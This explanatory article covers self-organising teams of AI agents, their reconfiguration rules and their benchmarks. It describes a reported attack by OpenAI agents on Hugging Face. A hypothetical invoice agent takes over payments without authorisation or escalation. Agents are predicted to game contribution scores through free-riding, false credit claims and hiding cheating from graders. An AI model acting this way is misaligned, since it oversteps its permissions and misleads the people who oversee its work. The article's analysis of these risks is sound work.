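# Self-organising teams of AI agents: how they adapt, what can go wrong, and how people oversee them

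## What a self-organising agent team is

A self-organising agent team is a group of AI agents whose roles, links or membership arise or change through the agents' own interaction while they work. Most systems of several agents instead give each agent a role and route the work between the roles, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*.

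The psychiatrist and engineer W. Ross Ashby brought the term "self-organizing" into science in 1947. Researchers have since applied it to crystals, ant colonies, markets and other systems in which order arises from many local interactions without a central plan. Self-organising AI agents reached the general news after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided up the work among themselves and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Reporters often call such a group a swarm. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* defines one as AIs that work together towards a shared goal, but that definition also fits a team with a rigid chain of command.

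### Agents, roles and links

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to work on a task. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next action. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business press, describes an agent as the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, and adds that many agents can use the same model. Permissions are what an agent is technically able and allowed to do.

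An invented company uses eight agents to check and pay its suppliers' invoices. A1 and A2 do intake. They read each invoice and enter the supplier, amount and bank account. A3 and A4 do matching, which means comparing each invoice with its order and delivery note. A5 looks for signs of fraud, such as a bank account that changed last week. A6 and A7 approve invoices, and A8 releases the money. These five jobs are the team's roles. Paying suppliers is a consequential operation, meaning that an error causes serious or hard-to-reverse harm to people, money, systems or rights.

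An interaction graph shows agents as points and the messages or assignments between them as lines. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) also labels the lines to show whether they stand for assignment, delegation, supervision, verification or reporting. The invoice team's graph is nearly a straight line from intake to payment, with one line running back from approval to intake for invoices that lack information. The team has no coordinator, which is an agent that gives work to others, whether people appointed it or it took on the role itself. A coordinator would appear as a point with many outgoing assignment lines.

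A team's configuration at a given moment can be written as $C = (A, r, E)$, where $A$ is the set of agents, $r$ gives each agent its role, and $E$ lists the ordered pairs of agents in which the first may send work or messages to the second. A reconfiguration is a change from one $C$ to another during operation. Permissions are not part of $C$ and may not match it. An agent can change roles and keep its old permissions, or hold permissions that its role never needed.

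*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation more fully, as a set of roles, the model that fills each role, a coordination mechanism, and a label marking each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. At most one role may be accountable, and the software checks this when it loads the team.

### Who sets the structure

In a fixed structure, people set the roles, links and chain of command before the work starts, and these do not change. OpenAI's early framework, Swarm, had a fixed structure despite its name. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"*, from October 2024, describes its two building blocks: routines, which are instructions plus tools, and handoffs, which pass a conversation from one agent to another. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent passes a question about the weather to a weather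 agent. The model determines when the handoff happens, but a developer wrote both agents and the path between them.

A second arrangement has one appointed controller who rearranges the team during the work. The controller can be an agent, such as a supervisor that calls in specialists when a request needs them. It can also be a group of people, as in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's account of how its agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's staff sorted the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. When the agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from other work. Staff also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, and used OpenAI's Codex software to consolidate the most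 useful insights from each group. This is good evidence that people can direct large reconfigurations from outside. It is weak evidence about self-organisation, because OpenAI does not describe how the agents split the work within their groups, where they sent 2.7 million messages on this problem.

In the third arrangement, the agents create the structure themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* reports a small example. Researchers at Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator gave 50 agents three hours to build a civilisation in the video game Minecraft. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes choosing a "sole fertilizer operator", whose only job was to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat. The agents both created the role and chose who would fill it through their own discussion, though the test was informal and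 doesn't show how often agents do this.

Real systems mix these arrangements. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of three models that learn how to work together from their own past attempts. One member reads the transcripts of earlier problems and proposes changes to when each member speaks, in what role, and what it sees. The team tries each proposal, and the procedure keeps up to ten strategies that worked, then freezes them before the team sees any new problem. The team therefore organises itself only during learning, and its structure is fixed by the time it works on new problems. In commercial products, choosing an arrangement can be almost as simple as changing a setting. Exame reports that OpenAI's developer tools can let the model choose which agent to call or make it follow a path set by the programmer. Anthropic's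 Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets agents message one another directly and share a task list.

### What changes, and what drives the change

Roles are the easiest thing to change. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that a role is a function an agent takes on when the task requires it, and that an agent can switch from architect to analyst without overhead. This seems right for the agent's instructions, which are only text. But an invoice agent that takes over payments also needs access to the bank, which a person or another system has to grant.

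Links change when A3 starts sending odd invoices straight to A6, skipping the fraud check. Membership changes when the team starts a ninth agent or drops one. Permissions change when A7 gains access to the bank. The team can also change the rules for making changes. For example, if it may move only one agent an hour and the agents agree to lift that limit, no role changes right away, but every later reconfiguration can go faster.

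A few types of signal prompt such changes. Some are local, where an agent reacts to what its neighbours do. In one task that Wang and colleagues studied, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same without being told to. Other changes follow feedback on results, as when Pappu's teams keep the strategies that solved problems. A team can also use a contribution score, an estimate of how much an agent added to the result, to decide how much influence that agent has later. Designers have based explicit rules on each of these signals.

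### Why developers want such teams

Speed is the obvious attraction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a study in which OpenAI and two partners gave thousands of agents one genetic change each to examine in data from mouse brain cells. The agents finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that reviewing the changes manually, one at a time, could take months to a year.

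Teams of agents may also be able to handle more text than a single agent. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the newsletter Understanding AI suggested in October 2026 that splitting the work could be a way round this limit. The mouse study is consistent with that idea. Given the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 scientific references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700. The number of references is a crude measure, but experts who did not know which system had written each report preferred the distributed agents' reports 75% of the time.

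None of this requires self-organisation, though. A person can easily decide in advance to assign one agent to each gene. Letting agents work out the division of labour makes sense when nobody knows it in advance, which is the problem Pappu and colleagues set out to solve, or when it stops being right partway through the work. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* notes that static structures work less well when the task or the agents' performance changes during the work.

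A standing manager could deal with both, but can also delay the whole team. Wang and colleagues compared flat teams of ten agents, which had no roles and shared a forum, with teams in which one agent handed out the work. On three tasks, the managed teams did worse than both the flat teams and agents working alone. On one of these, a hydrogeology problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Workers in the managed teams waited for the manager and could share findings only through it. Because they also lacked the forum, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a manager. The result is stronger evidence against making a manager the only channel of communication than against having a manager at all.

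The models also changed. In September 2026 interviews summarised by Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that older reasoning models learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to reach objectives together. So the models' cooperative habits are at least partly something OpenAI trained for. Brown attributes the progress mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful. He did not say what else had changed, and his account comes from within the company rather than from an independent source.

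*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a coding agent that started four or five workers did better than a solo agent, but the teams cost more and took longer, which weakens the argument that teams save time. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a chain of specialised agents on 134 simulated household tasks. With the number of model calls held equal, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference well within noise. When the team used two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both scored 73.9%.

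Larger teams bring diminishing returns. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, increasing the team from one agent to ten brought the biggest gain. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a parameter from economics, λ, to describe how much workers get in each other's way. He estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of one OpenAI model. In the usual formula, $n$ workers achieve as much per hour as $n^{\lambda}$ workers who never get in each other's way, so a hundred agents would do the work of 10 to 25.

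Wang and colleagues offer a formula for the choice of team size. Suppose a budget of $B$ agents buys $B/k$ separate teams of size $k$, an automatic scorer keeps the best team's result, and team scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The expected best score is then roughly

$$\mu_k + \sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

Agents working alone ($k=1$) get many draws, so the second term is large, but their mean is low. One huge team ($k=B$) gets a single draw and a second term of zero, so its result depends only on its mean, which fell as team size rose from 64 to 100 agents on all four tasks tested. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The researchers attribute part of this to copying, which helps a small team but makes a large one converge too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within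 ten minutes. The researchers had only one to five runs for each of the larger sizes.

The results may conflict because teams help most where agents can recognise good work. Wang's tasks ran for 12 hours with a scorer that the agents could consult at any time. Pappu and colleagues trained teams that averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, against 58.7% for their strongest member with about the same computation. Across eight benchmarks, the gain over that member was largest where correct reasoning was easy to tell from incorrect. Invoices are a mixed case, because agents can spot a wrong amount at once by checking the order, but a fraud may stay hidden for weeks.

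### The invoice team rearranges itself

Suppose 30 invoices an hour reach approval. A6 and A7 approve 15 each, but A8 can release only 20 payments an hour, so its queue grows by ten an hour. After six hours, 60 approved invoices are waiting. A8 posts a message that it cannot keep up, and A7 replies that it will release payments until the queue is gone.

| Role | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A1, A2 | A1, A2 |
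| Matching | A3, A4 | A3, A4 |
| Fraud check | A5 | A5 |
| Approval | A6, A7 | A6 |
| Payment | A8 | A7, A8 |

Payment can now clear 40 invoices an hour while A6 sends it 15, so its queue of 60 disappears in less than two and a half hours. Meanwhile, a new queue of about 36 builds up in front of A6, which may well set off the next move. The change looks sensible for throughput, but A7 approved about half of the 60 waiting invoices and can now pay them too. Accountants have long kept those two powers apart, because anyone who holds both can send out money without anyone else checking.

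The move also works only if A7 has access to the bank account. The company may have given all eight agents the same broad permissions on the first day to save trouble, or its software may grant permissions automatically with each role. Either way, no person considered whether A7 in particular should be able to release money.

Under a fixed structure, a person would have had to edit the team, and the company would know whom to ask. With an appointed coordinator, the company could trace the change through the coordinator to whoever appointed it, provided the coordinator's mandate covered payments. Here A8 described a problem and A7 offered help, and neither gave an order. The company could say it agreed to all such changes when it let the team organise itself, but it would have been consenting to an arrangement nobody had yet seen. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*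 includes a check for a single accountable owner, but that kind of check runs when the team loads, which is six hours too early here, and it would pass a team with no accountable owner.

It is unclear who authorised the new arrangement. Escalation would have settled this, because the agents would have passed the decision to a named person with the power to approve, change or stop it. But no step required them to escalate. Every invoice had its approval, every agent stayed within its permissions, and the queue got shorter.

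## Three rules by which a team changes its own structure

A7 started paying suppliers because A8 complained about its queue and A7 happened to reply. A designer can replace such accidents with a rule for when and how agents change their structure. Researchers have tested rules based on very different signals. In one, pairs of agents use their own records of load and messages to change who works for whom. In another, agents rate one another's answers and the team drops the lowest scorers. A third gives influence to agents whose answers are close to the team's average. None of the three lets agents choose their own roles. Other researchers have compared self-chosen roles directly with assigned ones.

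### Pairs of agents review their relation

The oldest of the three rules predates language models and comes from *Self-Organising Agent Organisations* (Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, 2009), which simulated organisations that started with up to 20 simple software agents. Each task was a tree of steps, each needing a particular service and some computation. An agent offered a few services and had a fixed capacity. After finishing a step, it had to find agents for the steps that followed.

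Any two agents were acquaintances, peers, or superior and subordinate. Acquaintances knew of each other but exchanged no work. An agent with a step to place tried to do it itself, then tried its subordinates, then its peers, and finally handed the step back to a superior. Steps took roundabout routes when agents had too few relations. But an agent had to look through its relations every time it placed a step, so having too many slowed the search and wasted capacity.

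At each time step, an agent $x$ picks some other agents at random and reviews its relation with each. For a given partner $y$, the two agents list the changes open to them, such as becoming peers or dissolving a relation. They estimate the value of each change as

$$V=\Delta load_x+\Delta load_y+\Delta load_{others}+\Delta cost_{messages}+\Delta cost_{change},$$

where savings count as positive and extra burdens as negative. Leaving things alone scores zero. The pair then makes whichever choice scores highest.

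The estimates come from the agents' own history. They work out what would have happened if the new relation had existed from the start. If $x$ takes $y$ as a subordinate, for example, the extra load on $x$ is

$$\Delta load_x=-M\cdot Asg_x\cdot\frac{filled_x}{t_x}.$$

Here $Asg_x$ is the number of steps $x$ has assigned to other agents, and $M$ is the effort of considering one more relation each time it assigns a step. The fraction is the share of $x$'s existence, $t_x$, that it spent at full capacity with work waiting, so the extra effort counts against the change only to the extent that $x$ was busy.

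Suppose A1, at intake, often needs order details that A4 holds, and must ask for them through A3. In 100 time steps, A1 has placed 200 pieces of work and been full for 20 steps. With $M$ at 0.5, the value in Kota's tests, the effect on A1 of taking A4 as a subordinate lowers $V$ by $0.5\times200\times0.2=20$ units. Suppose also that the effect on A4 subtracts 5, the effect on A3 adds 25, fewer messages add 20, and setting up the relation subtracts 1. Then $V=-20-5+25+20-1=19$, and A4 becomes A1's subordinate unless a peer relation scores higher.

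Reviewing relations takes capacity too. An agent with capacity $L$ and current load $l$ therefore reviews

$$k_t=\max\left\{1,\ \frac{L-l}{R},\ \text{acquaintances}\times\frac{\text{changes}_{t-1}}{k_{t-1}}\right\}$$

relations at time $t$, where $R$ is the cost of one review. Spare capacity goes into reviews, and even a busy agent carries out at least one. It does more if many of its last reviews led to a change. New agents need separate treatment because they have no history. An overloaded agent finds the service that is most common in its backlog and that its subordinates can't supply, then takes on a random agent offering that service.

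There is no stopping condition. The process runs as long as the organisation does, although relations stay put once no change scores above zero.

Over 1,500 tasks, teams using the rule earned around 80% of the profit of a central allocator. Profit here means rewards for timely work minus the costs of messages and reorganisation. The allocator had free and instant information about every agent's load, which no real team would have, so 80% is a good result. Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, in *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations*, later reported 70% to 90% across a wider range of scenarios. That version of the rule gave less weight to older interactions, which helped when agents' abilities changed.

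The gain over random reorganisation shrank from 40% of the allocator's profit to 10% as the agents became more alike, so it may be small in teams whose agents all run on the same language model. Reviews would also cost more in those teams if each one took a model call. In the simulation, letting every agent review all its relations pushed profits below zero once reviews became expensive.

A more serious problem for the invoice team is that the formula counts load and messages but not mistakes prevented. If the agent in the middle were A5, and the company had not listed the fraud check as a separate step, the same calculation would favour cutting A5 out.

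### Agents rate one another

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DyLAN, which changes a team's membership. People supply a pool of candidate agents and decide how many to keep. The candidates do a trial run, and the best of them form a smaller team that does the actual task.

Both the trial and the real work proceed in rounds. Each agent reads the task and the previous round's answers, then writes its own answer. Partway through, a separate language model ranks the answers, and only the agents with the top-ranked answers continue. The process ends when more than two thirds of the agents agree, or after a maximum number of rounds. Liu and colleagues took the two-thirds threshold from the result that a group of unreliable computers needs at least $3p+1$ members to tolerate $p$ faulty ones. This result offers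 little protection if the agents share a model and more than a third of them make the same mistake.

After the trial, DyLAN works out how much each agent contributed. Every agent has rated the answers it read from the round before. Let $w_{t-1,i,j}$ be agent $j$'s rating of agent $i$'s answer in round $t-1$. Starting from the last round and working backwards, the contribution of agent $i$ is

$$I_{t-1,i}=\sum_j I_{t,j}\,w_{t-1,i,j},\qquad I_i=\sum_t I_{t,i}.$$

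A rating therefore counts for more if the agent that gave it contributed more in the following round. The second equation adds up an agent's contributions over all rounds, and the agents with the highest totals join the team.

Suppose A3, A4 and A5 spend two rounds judging a disputed invoice, and their contributions in the second round are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their ratings of the first-round answers might be these:

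| Rater, with its weight | A3's answer | A4's answer | A5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A4 (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A5 (0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| First-round contribution | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Over both rounds, A3 totals 0.97, A4 0.59 and A5 0.44. If the company keeps two agents, it drops A5. A5 gave its own answer 0.8, but this barely raised its score because the other agents had already given A5 a low weight. This protects the team well against an agent that overrates its own answers, but the team could also lose the only agent that noticed a forged bank account.

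The published results date from the time of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. On 164 programming problems, a single agent solved 73.2% and DyLAN solved 82.9%. Cutting the programming team from 12 agents to 8 raised its score from 76.2% to 82.9% and reduced the average number of model calls from 23 to 17. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.5%. The largest gain from selection was in college mathematics, from 40% to 65%, but Liu and colleagues used only a fifth of the exam's questions, so each subject had few questions.

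In DyLAN, stopping early cut calls on MMLU by 66% and barely changed accuracy. Dropping agents partway through affected accuracy more, particularly on competition mathematics, where removing this step lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 33.8%. DyLAN is only partly self-organising because the ranker is outside the team.

### Influence for agents close to the average

*Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) describes SelfOrg, a method designed to work without a judge. SelfOrg changes the links between agents in response to the answers they have just given. It starts from the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members.

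The Shapley value of an agent is the average amount it adds when the members join the team one by one, taken over every possible order. Suppose A3 alone would catch 6 bad invoices, A5 alone would catch 4, and together they would catch 8, because they overlap on 2. If A3 joins first, it adds 6 and A5 adds 2. If A5 joins first, each adds 4. A3's Shapley value is therefore 5 and A5's is 3, which together account for all 8. For $N$ agents the formula is

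$$\phi_n=\sum_{S\subseteq[N]\setminus\{n\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{n\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every group without agent $n$, and $v(S)$ is the value that group achieves.

This is hard to use during live work because an exact calculation needs a value for each of the $2^N$ possible groups, which is 16 for four agents and over a million for twenty. It also needs a way to measure value, and a team that could already measure how good its answers were would have much less need for the score.

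SelfOrg replaces both with a measure of similarity. A small language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists by their direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle. Tastan and colleagues define a group's value as the similarity between its average embedding and the whole team's average. They then skip the groups altogether and score each agent directly:

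$$\psi_n=\cos(r_n,r_{avg}),$$

where $r_n$ is the agent's embedding and $r_{avg}$ the team's average. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Tastan and colleagues call this a "Shapley value-inspired approximation", which is a fair name for it.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Four or five agents answer the question independently, and SelfOrg scores their answers.
2. Each agent gets incoming links from up to two agents whose answers resemble its own, with a minimum similarity of 0.5.
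3. If the links form a loop, SelfOrg removes a link that runs from a lower scorer to a higher one. Messages can then flow in one direction, with high scorers upstream.
4. The agents revise their answers in that order, each reading what its links deliver. SelfOrg scores the new answers and rebuilds the links.
5. After at most three rounds, counting the initial one, SelfOrg averages the embeddings, weighted by score, and returns the existing answer closest to that average.

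An agent whose answer resembles many others can end up at the head of most links. Tastan and colleagues compare this agent to a spontaneously elected leader. It may lose the position in the next round.

SelfOrg was tested on exam-style questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

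| Model | One agent | DyLAN | SelfOrg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 | 41.24 | 37.82 | 45.05 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 | 66.76 | 62.76 | 70.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 | 67.82 | 66.29 | 68.95 |

SelfOrg had the highest average every time, though its lead over one agent on the largest model was about a point. On one set of algebra questions, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 65.35% to 73.62% but lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's from 81.10% to 80.71%. Four agents working for three rounds can also make as many as 12 model calls, while the single agent makes one. In the earlier comparison on household tasks, which held the number of calls equal, a team had almost no advantage.

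DyLAN's poor results should be read with some caution. With the Llama model, it did worse than a single agent overall only because of one test, where it scored 31.6% and the single agent scored 68.4%. Such a low score on one test looks more like a formatting problem or a bad fit with that test than a general failure of peer ratings. Single agents had also improved a great deal since DyLAN's first tests. GPT-3.5 alone solved 31.6% of the MATH competition problems, while the largest Qwen model solved 83%.

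### Three wrong agents and one right one

SelfOrg's score measures agreement, and the majority can be wrong. Suppose three agents give an answer with the embedding $(1,0)$ and a fourth gives one with $(0,1)$. The average is $(0.75,0.25)$. Each of the first three has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, and the fourth has 0.32. The fourth agent therefore has the least influence, even if it is the only one that is right. The final step makes this worse because its weighted average is even closer to the majority's answer, which lowers the fourth agent's similarity to 0.11.

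The lone agent scores low because SelfOrg uses similarity as a stand-in for value, not because of the shortcut in the calculation. Under SelfOrg's definition of value, the exact Shapley values are about 0.30 for each of the other three agents and 0.09 for the lone agent. If a group were instead worth 1 when it contained the right answer and 0 otherwise, as it would be with a checker that could always recognise that answer, the lone agent's Shapley value would be 1 and everyone else's would be 0.

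Tastan and colleagues prove that their shortcut preserves the exact ranking when two agents' scores are far enough apart, but this guarantee has little practical use. If no two embeddings are more than a right angle apart, the proof requires a gap of at least 2, but two scores can't differ by more than 1.

Tastan and colleagues' main argument for SelfOrg assumes that at least two agents are correct. It also assumes that any two correct answers have a similarity of at least $\alpha$, and that every other pair has a similarity of at most $\beta$, which is lower. If $c$ agents are correct, the proof gives them an advantage proportional to $(c-1)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is zero when only one is correct. Larger teams are more likely to contain two correct agents, as Tastan and colleagues point out, but their default team for mathematics has only four. If the agents are weak and each independently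 has a 30% chance of being right, there is a 35% chance that at least two are right and a 41% chance that exactly one is, a case the guarantee doesn't cover.

The argument also assumes that errors are spread over many different wrong answers. Two agents are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one if no single wrong answer has a probability above $p^2/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. For $p=0.3$, that limit is about 13%. Tastan and colleagues ran a small model 100 times on one arithmetic problem and found that the right answer recurred while the wrong ones varied. But one problem is weak evidence for a general assumption, and *ARBITER* (2026) reports that a model's repeated attempts at a question concentrate in a few clusters. A majority vote then picks the most stable cluster, which may be wrong even when some attempts gave the correct answer.

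In practice the lone agent may not even keep its answer. In the two-number example, its similarity to the others is zero, so it has no links to them and they can't persuade it to change. But real answers to the same question share much of their wording. In the sample that Tastan and colleagues plotted, right and wrong answers had similarities of roughly 0.8 or more, well above the 0.5 needed for a link, so the majority's answers would reach the dissenter. The paper *one axis no brake* gives the example of a model that answers correctly, sees three peers disagree, and changes its answer to match theirs.

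In SelfOrg's published results, the closest test of a lone expert is a team of four different models. On algebra questions, the strongest model alone scored 76.38%, the mixed team 66.14%, and a model picked at random 53.94%. Anyone who knew which model was strongest would therefore have done better to use it alone. Tastan and colleagues explain that success depends on agreement among strong members, so the second-best model effectively limits the team. On a broader knowledge test, the gap between the strongest model and the team was much smaller, at 51.60% against 50.40%.

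A correct minority can sometimes overturn a wrong majority. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) let sampled answers delegate their votes to one another and gained 1.5 percentage points over majority voting on a knowledge benchmark. The method overturned wrong majorities when their answers were only loosely similar and the correct minority's answers formed a tight cluster. However, a lone correct agent can't form a cluster, and the study drew 128 answers per question.

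When a team checks invoices, the lone dissenter is often the most important agent. Three agents may find that an invoice matches its order, while A5 notices that the supplier's bank account changed last week. Some groups in Anthropic's experiments also ignored a lone informed member, so the problem isn't limited to scoring formulas.

### Better links and better measures of value

Newer methods refine the links between agents but don't settle what makes a good score. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that lets agents send guidance only to those with strictly lower scores, and rebuilds the links after each round. Each agent receives guidance from at most $K$ others, so four agents with $K=2$ need no more than five messages per round. But a correct agent with a low score still can't send guidance to agents that score higher.

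*Proxifield* (2026) provides for dissent more explicitly. An agent sends a proposed action and its reasons to selected peers, and each peer must accept it, reject it or offer an alternative, and explain why. A5 could use this to object to a payment, but its reply would go only to the agent that made the proposal, so the objection could easily never reach the rest of the team.

A more direct remedy is to measure what the team achieves with and without each agent. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) does this for a system in which agents bid for tasks, judge one another's bids and learn from a shared memory. It calculates each agent's Shapley value from how well different groups of agents perform on their own. On coding tasks, the smallest model had a fairly high Shapley value even though the system rarely chose it to do the final work. Its judgements and contributions to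 memory helped the other agents, which a score based only on final answers would not have measured.

Calculating Shapley values can also take less computation when a team has a set workflow. *HiveMind* (2025) gives a value of zero to any group that couldn't complete the work and reuses results for equivalent groups, which keeps the Shapley values exact. For example, an invoice team with approval and payment but no intake can't process any invoices, so there is no need to run it. The saving depends on knowing which steps the work requires, which is harder when the agents keep changing them.

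Even measured performance depends on the test tasks. If no fraudulent invoice turns up during the trial, removing A5 changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero. The same can happen to any agent that guards against rare events, so a company that wants to keep such agents has to include those events in the trial or exempt the agents from the score.

### Gaming the score

A contribution score can also change how agents behave. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson predicts that if developers rewarded agents in training for their share of a team's success, the agents would free-ride, make deceptive claims of credit, and try to hide their work so that others couldn't take it. He doesn't report an experiment that tested this prediction.

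An agent's incentive to raise its score depends on how the score is used. In SelfOrg, a score lasts for one question, and a high score brings the agent no lasting benefit. If developers train models on the scores, or a team keeps its high scorers and drops the rest, training or selection can favour behaviour that raises the score, whether or not that behaviour helps the team.

Free-riding is easiest to see with SelfOrg's formula. If the dissenter in the example copies the majority's answer, its score rises from 0.32 to 1, though the team has learned nothing from it. The formula gives the same score to an agent that worked out the answer and one that repeated it. Agents can't copy in the first round, when they answer independently, but they can afterwards, when they read one another's work.

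Exact Shapley values don't solve this if they are calculated from finished work. Suppose one agent finds a solution worth 1 and another copies it. Each agent's file is worth 1 alone, and the two together are also worth 1, so each agent gets a Shapley value of one half. In the run where six teammates resubmitted a colleague's best solution, an equal split among the seven would leave the discoverer with a seventh of the credit. An agent rewarded this way gets more credit by keeping its methods to itself, even though sharing them helped the team. Anderson gives a similar example, in which research agents that can all see one another's code changes start to obscure their contributions.

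False claims work best where agents judge one another's text. A DyLAN rater reads an answer and may have no way to check the work behind it. If A7 writes that it confirmed a bank account with the supplier, its answer looks stronger whether or not it made the call. Kota's rule would also be vulnerable, because each agent supplies some of the figures in the calculation and could avoid new work by exaggerating its load. Kota and colleagues assumed that agents cooperate and deliberately left trust out of their model.

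There is still a reasonable case for rewarding contributions. An agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has little reason to make an effort, and one that loses something by helping the team may have reason to refuse. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide rewards among self-interested agents, so that each agent benefits from helping the group. According to the paper, agents often can't observe the long-term effects of their contributions, so its method has them negotiate over estimates. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (August 2026) also applies Shapley values to agent teams, but it reports only synthetic simulations and leaves tests with real language-model agents to a follow-up study.

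Developers can remove the copier's share of the credit by running the task again without the agent that found the solution. The copier then has nothing to copy, so its value alone falls to zero and the discoverer gets full credit. But a complete calculation for ten agents would take 1,024 such runs, which is why teams use ratings and similarity instead. Adding another language model to catch cheats takes less computation. Anderson doubts that it would be enough, because as long as cheating earns a high reward, training also favours agents that hide it from the grader.

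## An experiment comparing assigned roles with self-chosen roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, March 2026) tests teams whose agents pick their own roles. Dochkina ran eight language models in teams of 4 to 256 agents on invented business tasks, and compared several ways of dividing the work. Self-chosen roles worked well under one coordination protocol and badly under two others. The data therefore support only part of the paper's closing recommendation, which is to give agents a mission, a protocol and a capable model, and let them work out the roles. The successful protocol also left less to the agents than this recommendation suggests.

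The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest, such as a security review of a software interface, stayed within one field and took three to five steps. Multi-phase tasks took 10 to 20 steps across at least three fields, and their later phases depended on earlier ones. The hardest were conflict tasks, which had incomplete information and no single right answer. One example was a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief.

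### What each agent sees before it acts

The four main protocols differ in what an agent knows when it takes on a role. With Coordinator, one agent makes a plan and assigns the roles, and the others follow it. With Broadcast, agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements, and then decide. With Shared, each agent can look up which roles the team used on earlier tasks, but all decide at once, without knowing the others' current choices. With Sequential, agents take turns in a set order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then picks a role or skips the task.

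Suppose A3 and A4 have to divide the checks on an invoice. Under Shared, both may see that bank-account checks were useful last week and each do one, leaving the delivery note unchecked. Under Broadcast, both announce a bank-account check, notice the clash, and may both switch to the delivery note. Under Sequential, A4 reads A3's finished bank-account check and can see that the delivery note still needs checking.

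Dochkina first compared the protocols in a pilot with eight agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The scores are averages over multi-phase and conflict tasks.

| Protocol | What an agent sees first | Who picks its role | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator's plan | The coordinator | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Finished work of earlier agents | The agent | 0.724 |
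| Broadcast | The others' intentions | The agent | 0.510 |
| Shared | Roles used on earlier tasks | The agent | 0.503 |

Another language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The score is

$$Q=\frac{s_{acc}+s_{comp}+s_{coh}+s_{act}}{16},$$

so even the worst possible solution gets 0.25. Dochkina reports Sequential's lead over Shared as 44%, but that percentage would change if the scale started at zero. The average grades are easier to interpret, at 2.9 and 2.0 out of 4, and the gap between them is still large.

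A later test used 16 agents, stronger models and only multi-phase tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767, or average grades of about 3.5 and 3.1. Two open-source models had nearly the same advantage: DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 against 0.738, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 against 0.713. Sequential's lead over Coordinator is the paper's best-supported result, because it appeared with all three models over 120 tasks each. The later test left out Broadcast and Shared, so the 44% gap over full autonomy comes from one small model in teams of eight. Stronger models might duplicate each other's work less often.

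### A set order and a free choice of role

Sequential teams are only partly self-organising. In the configuration $C=(A,r,E)$, agents choose their roles $r$ and can drop out of the membership $A$, but the designer fixes the links $E$. Dochkina calls the protocol a hybrid, proposes three levels of human control to set its limits, and argues that neither full control nor full freedom works best. In the pilot, full freedom did clearly worse than full control.

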